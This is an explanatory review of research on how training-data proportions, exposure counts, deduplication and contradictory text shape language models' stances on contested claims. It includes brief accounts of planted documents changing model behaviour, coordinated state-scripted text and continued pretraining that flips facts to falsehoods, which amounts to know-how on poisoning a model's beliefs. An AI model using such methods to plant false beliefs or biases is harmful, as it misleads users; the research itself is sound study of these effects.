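# How small fractions of pretraining data shape the stances of language models on contested claims

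## From training text to a stated position

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it to make these predictions using a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. The corpus contains opposing accounts of nearly everything people argue about, such as who owns an island, whether a tax cut pays for itself, or how a war began. When someone asks about one of these disputes, the finished model often leans toward one account. Researchers have started to measure how that lean depends on the corpus, including on text that makes up well under one percent of it.

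### How a model learns from text

Training begins by splitting the text into tokens, the units a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which becomes six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in future. Chang and Bergen put the usual corpus at 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens in 2023. Corpora have grown since then. CulturaX, an open dataset that Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*, holds 6.3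 trillion.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of post-training for Olmo 3, a model with published training data. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective and applies it to example dialogues. Direct preference optimization then uses a different objective, training the model on human preferences between responses. The argument about frequencies below concerns next-token training, so it applies primarily to base models.

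### Why the loss favours matching frequencies

Developers score each prediction with a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the corpus.

Suppose 100 documents contain the words "the fire began in the". Ninety of them continue with "kitchen" (call it A) and ten with "cellar" (B), and nothing earlier in the documents hints at which is coming. A model that puts probability *q* on A and the rest on B has an average loss of

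L(*q*) = −0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope is zero where 0.9/*q* = 0.1/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.9. The loss falls from 0.693 at *q* = 0.5, where the model is undecided, to 0.325 at *q* = 0.9. It then rises to 0.470 at *q* = 0.99 and becomes infinite at *q* = 1. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.1 on each of the ninety A documents but raises it by 2.3 on each of the ten B documents.

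The same holds for any number of continuations. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's, plus a constant that no model can reduce (0.325 in the toy case). *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of loss as a measure of coverage, because a model with a low loss has to leave some probability on as much of the reference text as possible, including minority versions. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so the best *q* is still 0.9 even if the fire really did start in the cellar.

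Real models only partly reach this optimum. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of roughly 84,000 strings, the test compared the model's next-token probabilities with how often each token followed that string in Pythia's training corpus. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), about a fifth of the strings scored 0.0056 or below, a nearly perfect match. Agreement generally improved with model size.

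There was also a long tail of strings with bad fits. Many occurred only once or twice in the corpus, and the model had not memorized what followed them. Even some strings with over 10,000 occurrences fitted badly, and among such common strings the fit got worse as the continuations grew more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model). This problem for frequency matching may not carry over to disputed questions, because the worst common strings that Izzo lists have a spread equivalent to about 50 to 400 equally likely continuations, while a two-sided dispute has two. Longer inputs also fitted better.

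A larger difference between the toy case and a real dispute is that Izzo's counts require the exact same string, while a hundred articles about a fire will use a hundred different wordings. For those articles to act like the toy documents, the model has to treat their contexts as similar, and only experiments can show how far it does.

The model's answer also depends on how the program chooses tokens from their probabilities. If it samples them in proportion to those probabilities, "cellar" comes up about one time in ten. If it always takes the most probable token, which Chang and Bergen list among the common methods, "cellar" never comes up, even though the corpus is split 90:10.

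### Contested claims and stances

A claim is contested if the training text contains opposing versions of it, whether or not anyone knows which is true. A stance is a model's consistent tendency to support one side of such a claim, measured over many prompts. This definition of a stance follows Ceron and colleagues, who prefer the word to "bias" because many readers take a bias to be something that needs correcting. Saying that a model has a stance does not imply that it holds a belief. Researchers usually measure stances by comparing probabilities, sampling answers or having judges compare answers.

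To measure a model's stance, a researcher can write two opposed completions and compare their probabilities, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognize machine-written text, uses a careful version of this method. It takes the difference in log probability between two one-word answers and averages it over both orders of the options. It also excludes conditions in which the two answers together hold less than 30% of the probability. Without this exclusion, a researcher may measure a preference between two answers the model would hardly ever write.

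Test results can depend on how answer options are worded and tokenized. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish versions of the same tests, even in models with around 100 billion parameters. In two models that *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) examined, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token, so the first token alone cannot distinguish them.

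Comparing answers in pairs can also mislead, less obviously, when one side of the claim comes in several forms. If half the text gives one answer and the other half is split evenly among five others, a model that only matches frequencies gives the first answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1. The first answer then wins every pairing, so the model appears to prefer it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error, then compared the probability of the correct solution with the summed probability of every error the generator could have produced. Frequency matching alone scores exactly 50% on that measure. In the largest model of the main experiment, the correct solution beat the single error from the corpus in 87.4% of pairs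 but held only 59.0% of the summed probability. Length also affects these comparisons, because each added token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

A model's probabilities and its written answers can disagree. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, tested models' use of pronouns both ways and got conflicting results on 20.2% of instances. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the answer with the most probable first token differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the largest.

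Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools. They wrote each in six versions (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement with the opposite meaning) and combined every version with 12 different instructions. They then sampled 30 answers to each of the resulting 72 prompts, or 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 means that the model's answers almost always support the policy, a score near −1 means that they almost always oppose it, and a score near 0 means that they are mixed. The negated and opposite versions help to detect a model that agrees with any statement it is given.

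A model's measured stance depends a good deal on which answers the format allows. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose them on 48.2% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. A forced choice would have recorded all of those answers as taking a side. The measured stance also depends on how a study counts refusals. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), OpenAI's GPT refused 7% of the time on abortion and Google's Gemma refused every time. DeepSeek shifted toward the user's side with a slope of 1.53 when the paper counted only genuine answers, and 0.36 when it counted every refusal as a 5 on the stance scale.

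Language models seem far less likely to decline a request for a piece of writing than a request for a position. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers issues in the Swedish election, found refusals in 0.9% of 146,350 outputs. The comparison is rough because the issues and models differ from those in the abortion test, but a low rate of stated opinions does not rule out one-sided text.

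Language may affect a model's stance more than any of the factors above. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, and language accounted for five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A stance measured in English may therefore not hold in other languages.

**Judging pairs of answers.** A judge can read two open-ended answers and pick the one more favourable to a given side. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) notes that psychologists have long found such comparisons easier and more reliable than ratings on a scale. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each came from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3%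 of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

A win rate like 75.3% shows the direction and consistency of a difference, but not its size. Both answers might be critical of the government, one slightly less than the other. Language models used as judges also make errors. The three that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested agreed with people around 70% of the time, and all favoured whichever answer came second. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had a panel of models rate stances on a scale, and the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.626, though on a deliberately hard sample.

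Researchers can check for this. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used a second judge, hid the names of the countries and had two people score 50 pairs blind. Waight and colleagues corrected their machine labels against a human-labelled sample, and the estimates barely changed.

### Four ways to count the text behind a claim

The training text needs to be described as carefully as the model's stated position. If a corpus of 10 million documents contains 11,000 that discuss some dispute, with 10,000 on side A and 1,000 on side B, the question "how much of the corpus supports B?" has at least four answers.

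The corpus share of B is its percentage of the whole corpus, here 0.01%. Its on-topic share is its percentage of the text about that subject, here 1,000 out of 11,000 documents, or about 9%. Its absolute count is 1,000 documents, whatever the size of the corpus. Exposures are the times the claim appears during training, in the same or different words. If every B document states the claim once, one pass through the corpus gives 1,000 exposures and three passes give 3,000.

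Now remove the 1,000 B documents. The corpus changes by 0.01%, which nobody looking at its overall composition would notice. The on-topic split goes from about 91:9 to 100:0, and if frequency matching holds, the best probability for B drops from 9% to nothing. Other changes move the four quantities in different combinations:

| Change to the corpus or training | Corpus share of B | On-topic share of B | Absolute count of B | Exposures to B |
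|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove all B documents | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Add 10 million unrelated documents | 0.005% | 9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove 9,000 A documents | 0.01% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove nine tenths of both sides | 0.001% | 9% | 100 | 100 |
| Train for three passes | 0.01% | 9% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Even these figures depend on whether the unit is documents or tokens. Side B has 9% of the on-topic documents, but if its documents are twice as long as side A's, it has 17% of the on-topic tokens.

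In real corpora, too, the percentage depends on which documents are counted. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, almost 24% matched. The same material would make up less than 1.64% of the whole multilingual dataset.

The toy case suggests that on-topic share is the quantity that matters, since unrelated text doesn't affect the count of what follows "the fire began in the". But Izzo's rare strings cast doubt on this. A model that has seen a claim only twice may not reproduce it at all, however lopsided the split, so the absolute count or the number of exposures could matter too. The question is therefore which of the four quantities drives a model's stance, and how strongly. The answer also bears on whether a rule that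 sets a percentage for some kind of content targets the right quantity.

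## How often a model must see a claim before it can repeat it

A model can take a side on a claim only if training has left some trace of that claim in its parameters. Izzo's work with rare strings suggested that one or two exposures are often too few. Other researchers have found that the number needed depends on the size of the model, what else is in the corpus, and whether the claim is repeated in the same words.

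### Early counts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents contained the pair and over 55% when 10,000 did. These counts overstate how often the model saw each fact, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

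People who had the source text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted from C4, a web corpus, every document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 when a question had lost many documents. When a question had lost only a few, both models did about equally poorly.

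In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of up to half a billion parameters only on invented biographies and controlled how many times the models saw each fact. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and each biography holds about 48 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

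How much a model retains also depends on the rest of the corpus. In one test, Allen-Zhu and Li kept 100 exposures per fact in the biographies they wanted the model to learn, but filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the model to learn. The model's capacity for the original biographies fell by a factor of 20. When the same seven eighths instead repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, capacity did not fall. The original biographies had the same corpus share and number of exposures in both runs, so neither number alone is enough to predict what a model will retain. Adding a marker to the start of each original biography, much like a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

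### What one exposure does, and how it fades

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) planted a random sequence in a very small corpus. After one pass, the model gave it 8 times the probability of a comparable sequence it had never seen. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied a model of realistic size. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw 40 of the passages once, 40 of them ten times in identical words, and 40 of them ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures.

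The log probability of the correct phrase jumped with each exposure, and the gain then shrank until the next one. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. A version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, so additional training doesn't seem to make a model learn new facts faster.

The gain fades quickly at first and then slowly. Between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ after the last exposure, the fraction of the gain that survives falls by about

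*a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁).

For passages repeated word for word, *a* was about 0.25 in the version trained on 500 billion tokens. That model would lose a quarter of its gain between step 100 and step 1,000, and another quarter by step 10,000. If the trend continues, the gain reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer that this interval is a "learnability threshold", and that if exposures are further apart, the model forgets each one before the next and more training won't help.

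The figure of 100 billion is rough because the researchers measured the gain's decline over only about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the rest. With smaller training batches (128 sequences instead of 2,048), the estimate fell to about 3 billion.

A threshold of this kind is a rate. One exposure per 100 billion tokens means 10 exposures in a trillion tokens and 100 in ten trillion, so a fixed number of documents should have less effect as the corpus grows. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each, into one corpus of 100 billion tokens and another of 500 billion. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. For the same number of copies, models trained on the smaller corpus memorized the text better.

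### A share below which almost nothing sticks

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a much sharper threshold in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with ordinary web text and varied the mixing ratio *r*, the biographies' share of the corpus. Each time a biography appeared, its sentences were in a new order and drew on a small set of templates. To test the model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

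A model with 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people mixed with other text, did no better than guessing when biographies made up 20% of the training text. Its accuracy was 0.8% when the share was 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 40.4% at 40% and 58.1% at 45%. When the share was held fixed, models below a critical size learned almost nothing, and accuracy quickly rose past 60% above that size. A larger share of biographies lowered the critical size.

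Gu and colleagues tested whether models below the threshold just needed more training. They kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached full capacity with a third as many exposures, but they had no web text to learn at the same time.

The model was also large enough to hold the biographies, but training had used the space for something else. At about 46 bits per person, 320,000 people come to roughly 15 million bits, and a model of this size can store about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

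### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack of limited size with the items that have the most value per unit of space. The size of the knapsack is the model's capacity *M*, and the value of storing a bit is how much it lowers the average loss.

Suppose every biographical fact is equally common, with a frequency *p* within the biographies. Each bit spent on these facts lowers the loss on biographies by *p*, and so lowers the loss on the whole mixture by *r* · *p*. This stays the same until the model has stored every fact. Web text gives diminishing returns, because a model learns its most useful patterns first. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as *A* · *M*^(−α), plus a constant, then one more bit lowers it by α*A*/*M*^(α+1). The biographies are worth storing only when

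*r* · *p* > (1 − *r*) · α*A* / *M*^(α+1).

If one more bit of a model's capacity would lower the loss by 10 units when used for web text but only 8 when used for biographies, all of the capacity goes to web text. If a larger share of biographies in the training data raises the 8 to 12, the biographies come first. The change is abrupt because the biographical facts are equally common, so the benefit of storing each one exceeds that of web text at the same point.

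In a real corpus, some facts are far more common than others, so they would cross the threshold one at a time. That may be why Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose gradually. Gu and colleagues also expect jumps to be less visible in mixed datasets such as Wikipedia, though they think the threshold still applies to each fact.

When *r* is small, the critical share follows a power law:

*r*\* ∝ 1 / (*p* · *M*^(α+1)).

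With *S* equally common facts, *p* is proportional to 1/*S*, so the critical share is proportional to *S*/*M*^(α+1), which rises with the number of facts and falls with the size of the model. Each fact must make up a share of the corpus proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), regardless of how many other facts there are.

Gu and colleagues tested the exponent by giving 10,000 biographies very unequal frequencies, keeping their total at 1% of the text, and looking for the rarest group that models of each size could still learn. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the web-text losses (α ≈ 0.283) and measured 1.152. A model ten times larger should therefore learn facts about 19 times rarer according to the prediction (10^1.283), or 14 times rarer according to the measurement (10^1.152).

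The experiments with a 410-million-parameter model let us check whether the number of facts matters. Some runs included fewer than the original 1.28 million people but kept the biographies' total share at 20%, so each remaining person came up more often.

| People in the training text | Corpus share of all biographies | Share per person (parts per million) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.4% |
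| 1,280,000 | 30% | 0.23 | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 0.28 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 20% | 0.31 | 37.5% |
| 1,280,000 | 40% | 0.31 | 80% |

(The scores for the reduced sets seem to count all 1.28 million people, including those the model never saw, which would explain why they are lower than 80%.)

When biographies make up 20% of the text, the threshold lies between 720,000 and 800,000 people, which means each person accounts for 0.25 to 0.28 parts per million of the text. For the full set of 1.28 million people, this gives a predicted critical share of 32% to 36%. The actual jump came between 30% and 40%.

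The power law predicts the effect of model size less well. The 70-million-parameter model needed 0.8 to 0.9 parts per million for each person, about three times as much as the 410-million-parameter model. The power law predicts eight to ten times as much. This may be because the theory assumes fully trained models, while both models were trained on the same 32 billion tokens and the larger one would need more to be fully trained. The exponent is more useful for describing the trend than for calculating a particular model's threshold.

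For real facts, Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often a subject appears in the training data. In three families of open models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity needed again fell with model size roughly as a power law, but the slope differed between families.

### The same words or different words

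Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording repeated text makes little difference to how much a model can store. Training a thousand times on one fixed biography per person gave a capacity of nearly 2 bits per parameter, slightly less than training on a thousand differently worded biographies per person. But the earlier work they built on found that a model trained on only one fixed biography per person can recite each biography and still answer almost no questions about it, even after practice on questions about other people.

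Chang and colleagues found a smaller difference between identical copies and paraphrases. Identical copies produced larger jumps in probability, even on test sentences with new wording, but in most comparisons these gains also faded faster, and the two reached similar levels by the end of the run. In the version of OLMo trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, however, gains on reworded sentences faded equally fast after both, and gains on sentences that combined several facts faded faster after paraphrases. OLMo's earlier training on a great deal of varied text may have helped it use facts that appeared in only one wording.

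O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3, a finished open model, a series of invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model trained either on the bare statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. When trained on the bare statement, the model could often repeat the fact but not use it, for instance to work out that a Zorvathine vessel could not hold liquid nitrogen. Lenient marking, which accepts a restatement of the fact, gave scores 26 to 28 points higher than strict marking after training on the bare statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Repeating the bare statement more often did not consistently improve the model's ability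 to use the fact.

These results help explain how deduplication affects a contested claim. Developers routinely deduplicate a corpus by removing exact or nearly exact copies of documents. Suppose sides A and B of a dispute have 1,000 documents each, but 700 of B's are copies of one press release. Deduplication leaves B with 301 documents, and its share of the documents on the topic drops from 50% to about 23%. If B's supporters had reworded the release 700 times, most of those versions would probably survive, because deduplication compares text rather than claims, and B would keep a share close to 50%. The copies that deduplication removes may also be less useful to the model than their number suggests, at least for answering questions in new words.

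### Spacing and timing

The timing of exposures matters because their effects fade. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with the inserted text confined to different phases of pretraining, and found that a model can forget text it stops seeing. They therefore suggest that developers place sensitive material early in training. By the same reasoning, a framing concentrated in the last part of training should have more influence than an equal amount of it at the start.

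Whether a model remembers a fact can depend more on what it reads afterwards than on how it first learned the fact. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in sequence, it answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if all the facts were taught as bare statements, and 46% if all were taught through varied examples. They then varied separately how the model learned one fact and how it learned the ten that followed. Retention of the original fact was 8% to 9% when the later facts were bare statements and 44% to 48% when they were varied examples. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Each update was made to a finished model and covered only one fact, so the forgetting was probably much more severe than in pretraining, where every batch mixes thousands of subjects.

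*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) adapted the spaced repetition used in flashcard programs to continued pretraining, the further training of a finished model on new text. An old passage comes back soon if the model predicts it badly, and after a longer interval if the model predicts it well. A small model, TinyLlama, scored 54.3% on questions about older Wikipedia text before the update. Training on new text alone lowered this to 11.7%. When old passages made up a nominal 20% of each batch, the score was 25.2% if they were chosen at random and 49.0% if they were scheduled. The difference was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 46.2% with random passages and 51.6% with scheduled ones.

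The TinyLlama result may partly reflect trouble with the test format. The questions are multiple choice, modeled on a four-option benchmark where guessing scores 25%, so a score of 11.7% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. The share of old text can also depart from the nominal 20% when too few passages are due for review. Even so, the same nominal share preserved different amounts of knowledge depending on which passages the schedule repeated and when.

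### How a critical share of 30% fits with a few hundred documents

These thresholds seem to conflict with experiments, covered later, in which a few hundred planted documents change a model's behaviour. In the biography experiments, data could make up 20% of the corpus and still have no measurable effect.

Most of the gap comes from the number of facts. The 20% covered 1.28 million people. For a single person, the threshold in the 410-million-parameter model was about 0.25 to 0.28 parts per million, or less than 0.00003% of the corpus. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so the threshold is one appearance in every 360 to 400 million tokens, or 80 to 90 exposures in a run of 32 billion tokens. No one has tested whether the formula holds for a single fact, but the experiment with unequal frequencies suggests it does, since models learned the most common biographies even though all 10,000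 together made up only 1% of the text.

The number of exposures also depends on what counts as one fact. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, a fact's frequency includes every context that calls for the same answer. Three hundred biographies of different people then give one exposure to each person's facts, but 300 articles that praise the same policy in different words could work as 300 exposures to one claim if the model treats them as similar.

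Model size could explain why a fixed number of documents sometimes seems to be enough in corpora of very different sizes. The number of exposures a fact needs is its critical share multiplied by the number of training tokens. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger is trained on ten times as much text. With the measured exponent, the critical share falls by a factor of 14, so a fact that needed 100 exposures would need about 70. The required count would therefore stay nearly constant when the model and the corpus grow together. If the corpus grew fivefold and the model stayed the same size, the count would also rise fivefold, which agrees with the dilution that Wei and colleagues observed. The exponent comes from invented biographies, so this argument may not apply to other kinds of planted behaviour.

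The experiments also measure different things. Gu and colleagues required exact recall, whereas a stance can shift as soon as one answer becomes somewhat more probable than another. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the fact's statement typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. A test that compares probabilities could therefore detect an influence that such questions miss. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the biography experiments show the same abrupt change in the loss, which does reflect small shifts in probability.

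Almost all of these experiments used invented facts that nothing else in the corpus contradicts. When a claim is contested, the corpus also contains text that gives the opposite answer, so a model may retain both versions and still give one more often.

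## How a model settles between contradictory versions

If a model has seen both sides of a dispute often enough to retain them, the toy calculation about the fire predicts that it will give each side a probability equal to that side's share of the text on the subject, regardless of which side is true. Researchers have tested this by training models on text that contradicts itself in known proportions. The prediction is a good first approximation. Models depart from it mainly when one side is less consistent than the other, or when one side's text resembles the kind that usually disagrees with the rest of the corpus.

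### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov's work with mathematical problems is the cleanest test because a researcher can list every wrong answer the training text might have contained. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus for models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus, the errors were random. One solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11, and the next would contain an unrelated error. In another corpus, every incorrect solution to the same type of problem followed the same wrong rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

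The score is the correct solution's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum covers every false solution the program could have written for that problem (12 on average in the random corpus). Frequency matching alone gives 50%, because only one of these appears in the training text, and it appears as often as the correct solution.

When the false solutions contained random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than frequency predicts. When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. The false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings get more probability, so this small shortfall doesn't show a preference for falsehood. When both solutions were the same length,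 the correct one's share was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models therefore gave a wrong rule about as much probability as the right one, as long as the wrong rule applied everywhere.

Krestnikov later trained models with up to 3.08 billion parameters and found the same contrast.

| False solutions in the corpus | Parameters | Share predicted by frequency | Measured share of correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
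| One random error per problem | 86 million | 50% | 59.0% |
| Two random errors per problem | 86 million | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors per problem | 86 million | 20% | 36.1% |
| One consistent false rule | 86 million | 50% | 48.8% |
| Random errors | 3.08 billion | 50% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 3.08 billion | 50% | 49.3% |
| Errors that follow a learnable pattern | 3.08 billion | 50% | 43.7% |

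(The rows with two and four errors come from a slightly different set of problems, on which a single random error gave 56.3%.)

When random errors outnumber correct solutions, the correct solution loses probability but still exceeds its frequency by at least as much as before. When the errors are consistent, the smallest model usually favours the false version if it is the majority. Krestnikov varied the mix and found that this model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text was false, and in 90% when 80% was. These percentages are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the model assigned to the false solution. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would favour the majority version in every pair, so the smallest model follows the majority less reliably than a perfect frequency matcher would.

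The three smaller models in the main experiment did not favor correct solutions even over random errors, scoring between 18.6% and 44.1%. This is partly because small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems without errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, while the smallest assigned it only 64.1%. A small model might therefore slightly favor correct solutions in a way this test cannot detect.

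### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper made stronger claims because it compared the correct solution with one error at a time. The correct answer easily wins such comparisons when the false side's probability is spread over many answers. Here, that made a nine-point advantage over chance look like a 37-point advantage.

This affected the paper's central argument, that models reject a false system more strongly the more information it takes to describe. The main evidence came from corpora with several wrong rules for each type of problem. Going from one wrong rule to two raised the correct solution's wins from 47% to 79% of pairs, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The wins rose because the second rule divided the false side's probability between two answers. Another experiment, in which the false rule relied on an increasingly long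 table of constants, failed in the same way. Krestnikov withdrew the argument, along with the claims that consistent errors do worse than chance and that the preference for correct answers exists at every model size.

It does seem to matter whether the model can predict the error from the problem. Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed and changed the rule for choosing among them. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was 54% to 57% in models of 418 million parameters and above. When a single digit of the problem determined the choice, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the particular error used in the corpus. The saved results can't show whether the share fell below 50% because the models moved toward the false system or only because they became less sure of the right answer.

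The finding about consistent rules has an exception. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, the model favored the correct solution 55.6% of the time, so it would be too strong to say that models never discount a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

### A united side against a divided one

Many systems output only the most probable answer, so a version found in a minority of the text can win if the rest is split among several others, even when the model isn't biased toward any version. Suppose 40% of the text about a plane crash blames a storm, and the other 60% is split evenly among four other causes. A model that matches these frequencies gives the storm a probability of 0.4 and each other cause 0.15. A system that always picks the most probable answer will name the storm every time, although most of the text gives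 a different cause. If the other 60% had all given the same cause, the system would name that cause instead.

Krestnikov's models show a similar pattern when they write out their own solutions, always choosing the most probable token. After training on a corpus that was half wrong, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems when the errors were random and 35.5% when they followed a consistent false rule. For a contested claim such as the storm explanation, the share of on-topic text that disputes it is therefore a poor guide to the answer users will see. The result also suggests why coordinated text, such as state-scripted news, might influence a model's answers more than its share of the corpus would predict.

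Mathematical problems are unusual disputes, though, because each has a provable answer, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov tried the same idea on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing the names in them. When each name always had the same replacement, so that every "France" became "Japan", the original paragraph won 46% to 49% of comparisons, about what frequency predicts. When each replacement was random, there were too many possible false versions to compute a share. The experiment therefore extends to ordinary prose the evidence that models fail to discount consistent falsehoods, but not the evidence that they discount random ones.

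A false statement about the real world also tends to clash with other text. If a newspaper gives the wrong date for a flood, weather records and insurance claims may contradict it. Krestnikov imitated this by adding steps that tied the false results to other kinds of calculation. The correct solution then won 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with roughly half without those steps. The experiment measured only pairs, so it may have the same flaw as the withdrawn experiments.

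### Contradicting what a model already knows

In the experiments so far, models were trained on both versions from the start. A developer who updates a finished model with new text may instead introduce a false version of something the model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka studied this in *Layer of Truth* (2026), using Qwen2.5, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood (hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck) and wrote both versions as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text. They then continued pretraining the models on this material alone.

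| False versions in the new text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Answers that matched neither version typically made up 25% to 35% of the total at every ratio, so the false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did little to make the models more undecided. Excluding these answers allows a rough comparison with frequency matching. Of the remaining answers, about 7% to 14% were false when 10% of the text was false, 36% to 51% when half was, and at least 73% when nearly all or all of it was. These shares follow the ratio in the new text fairly well but lean somewhat toward the original answer at the higher ratios, as one would expect if the earlier pretraining still had some influence.

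The averages don't show that the models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then switched quickly. With entirely false text, the switch became visible after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps. Some of this abruptness may come from how Churina and colleagues recorded preferences. They counted a fact as flipped once the false answer became more probable than the true one, so even a slow drift in probability could register as a sudden switch. But the overall rate also jumped, which means many facts flipped at about the same time.

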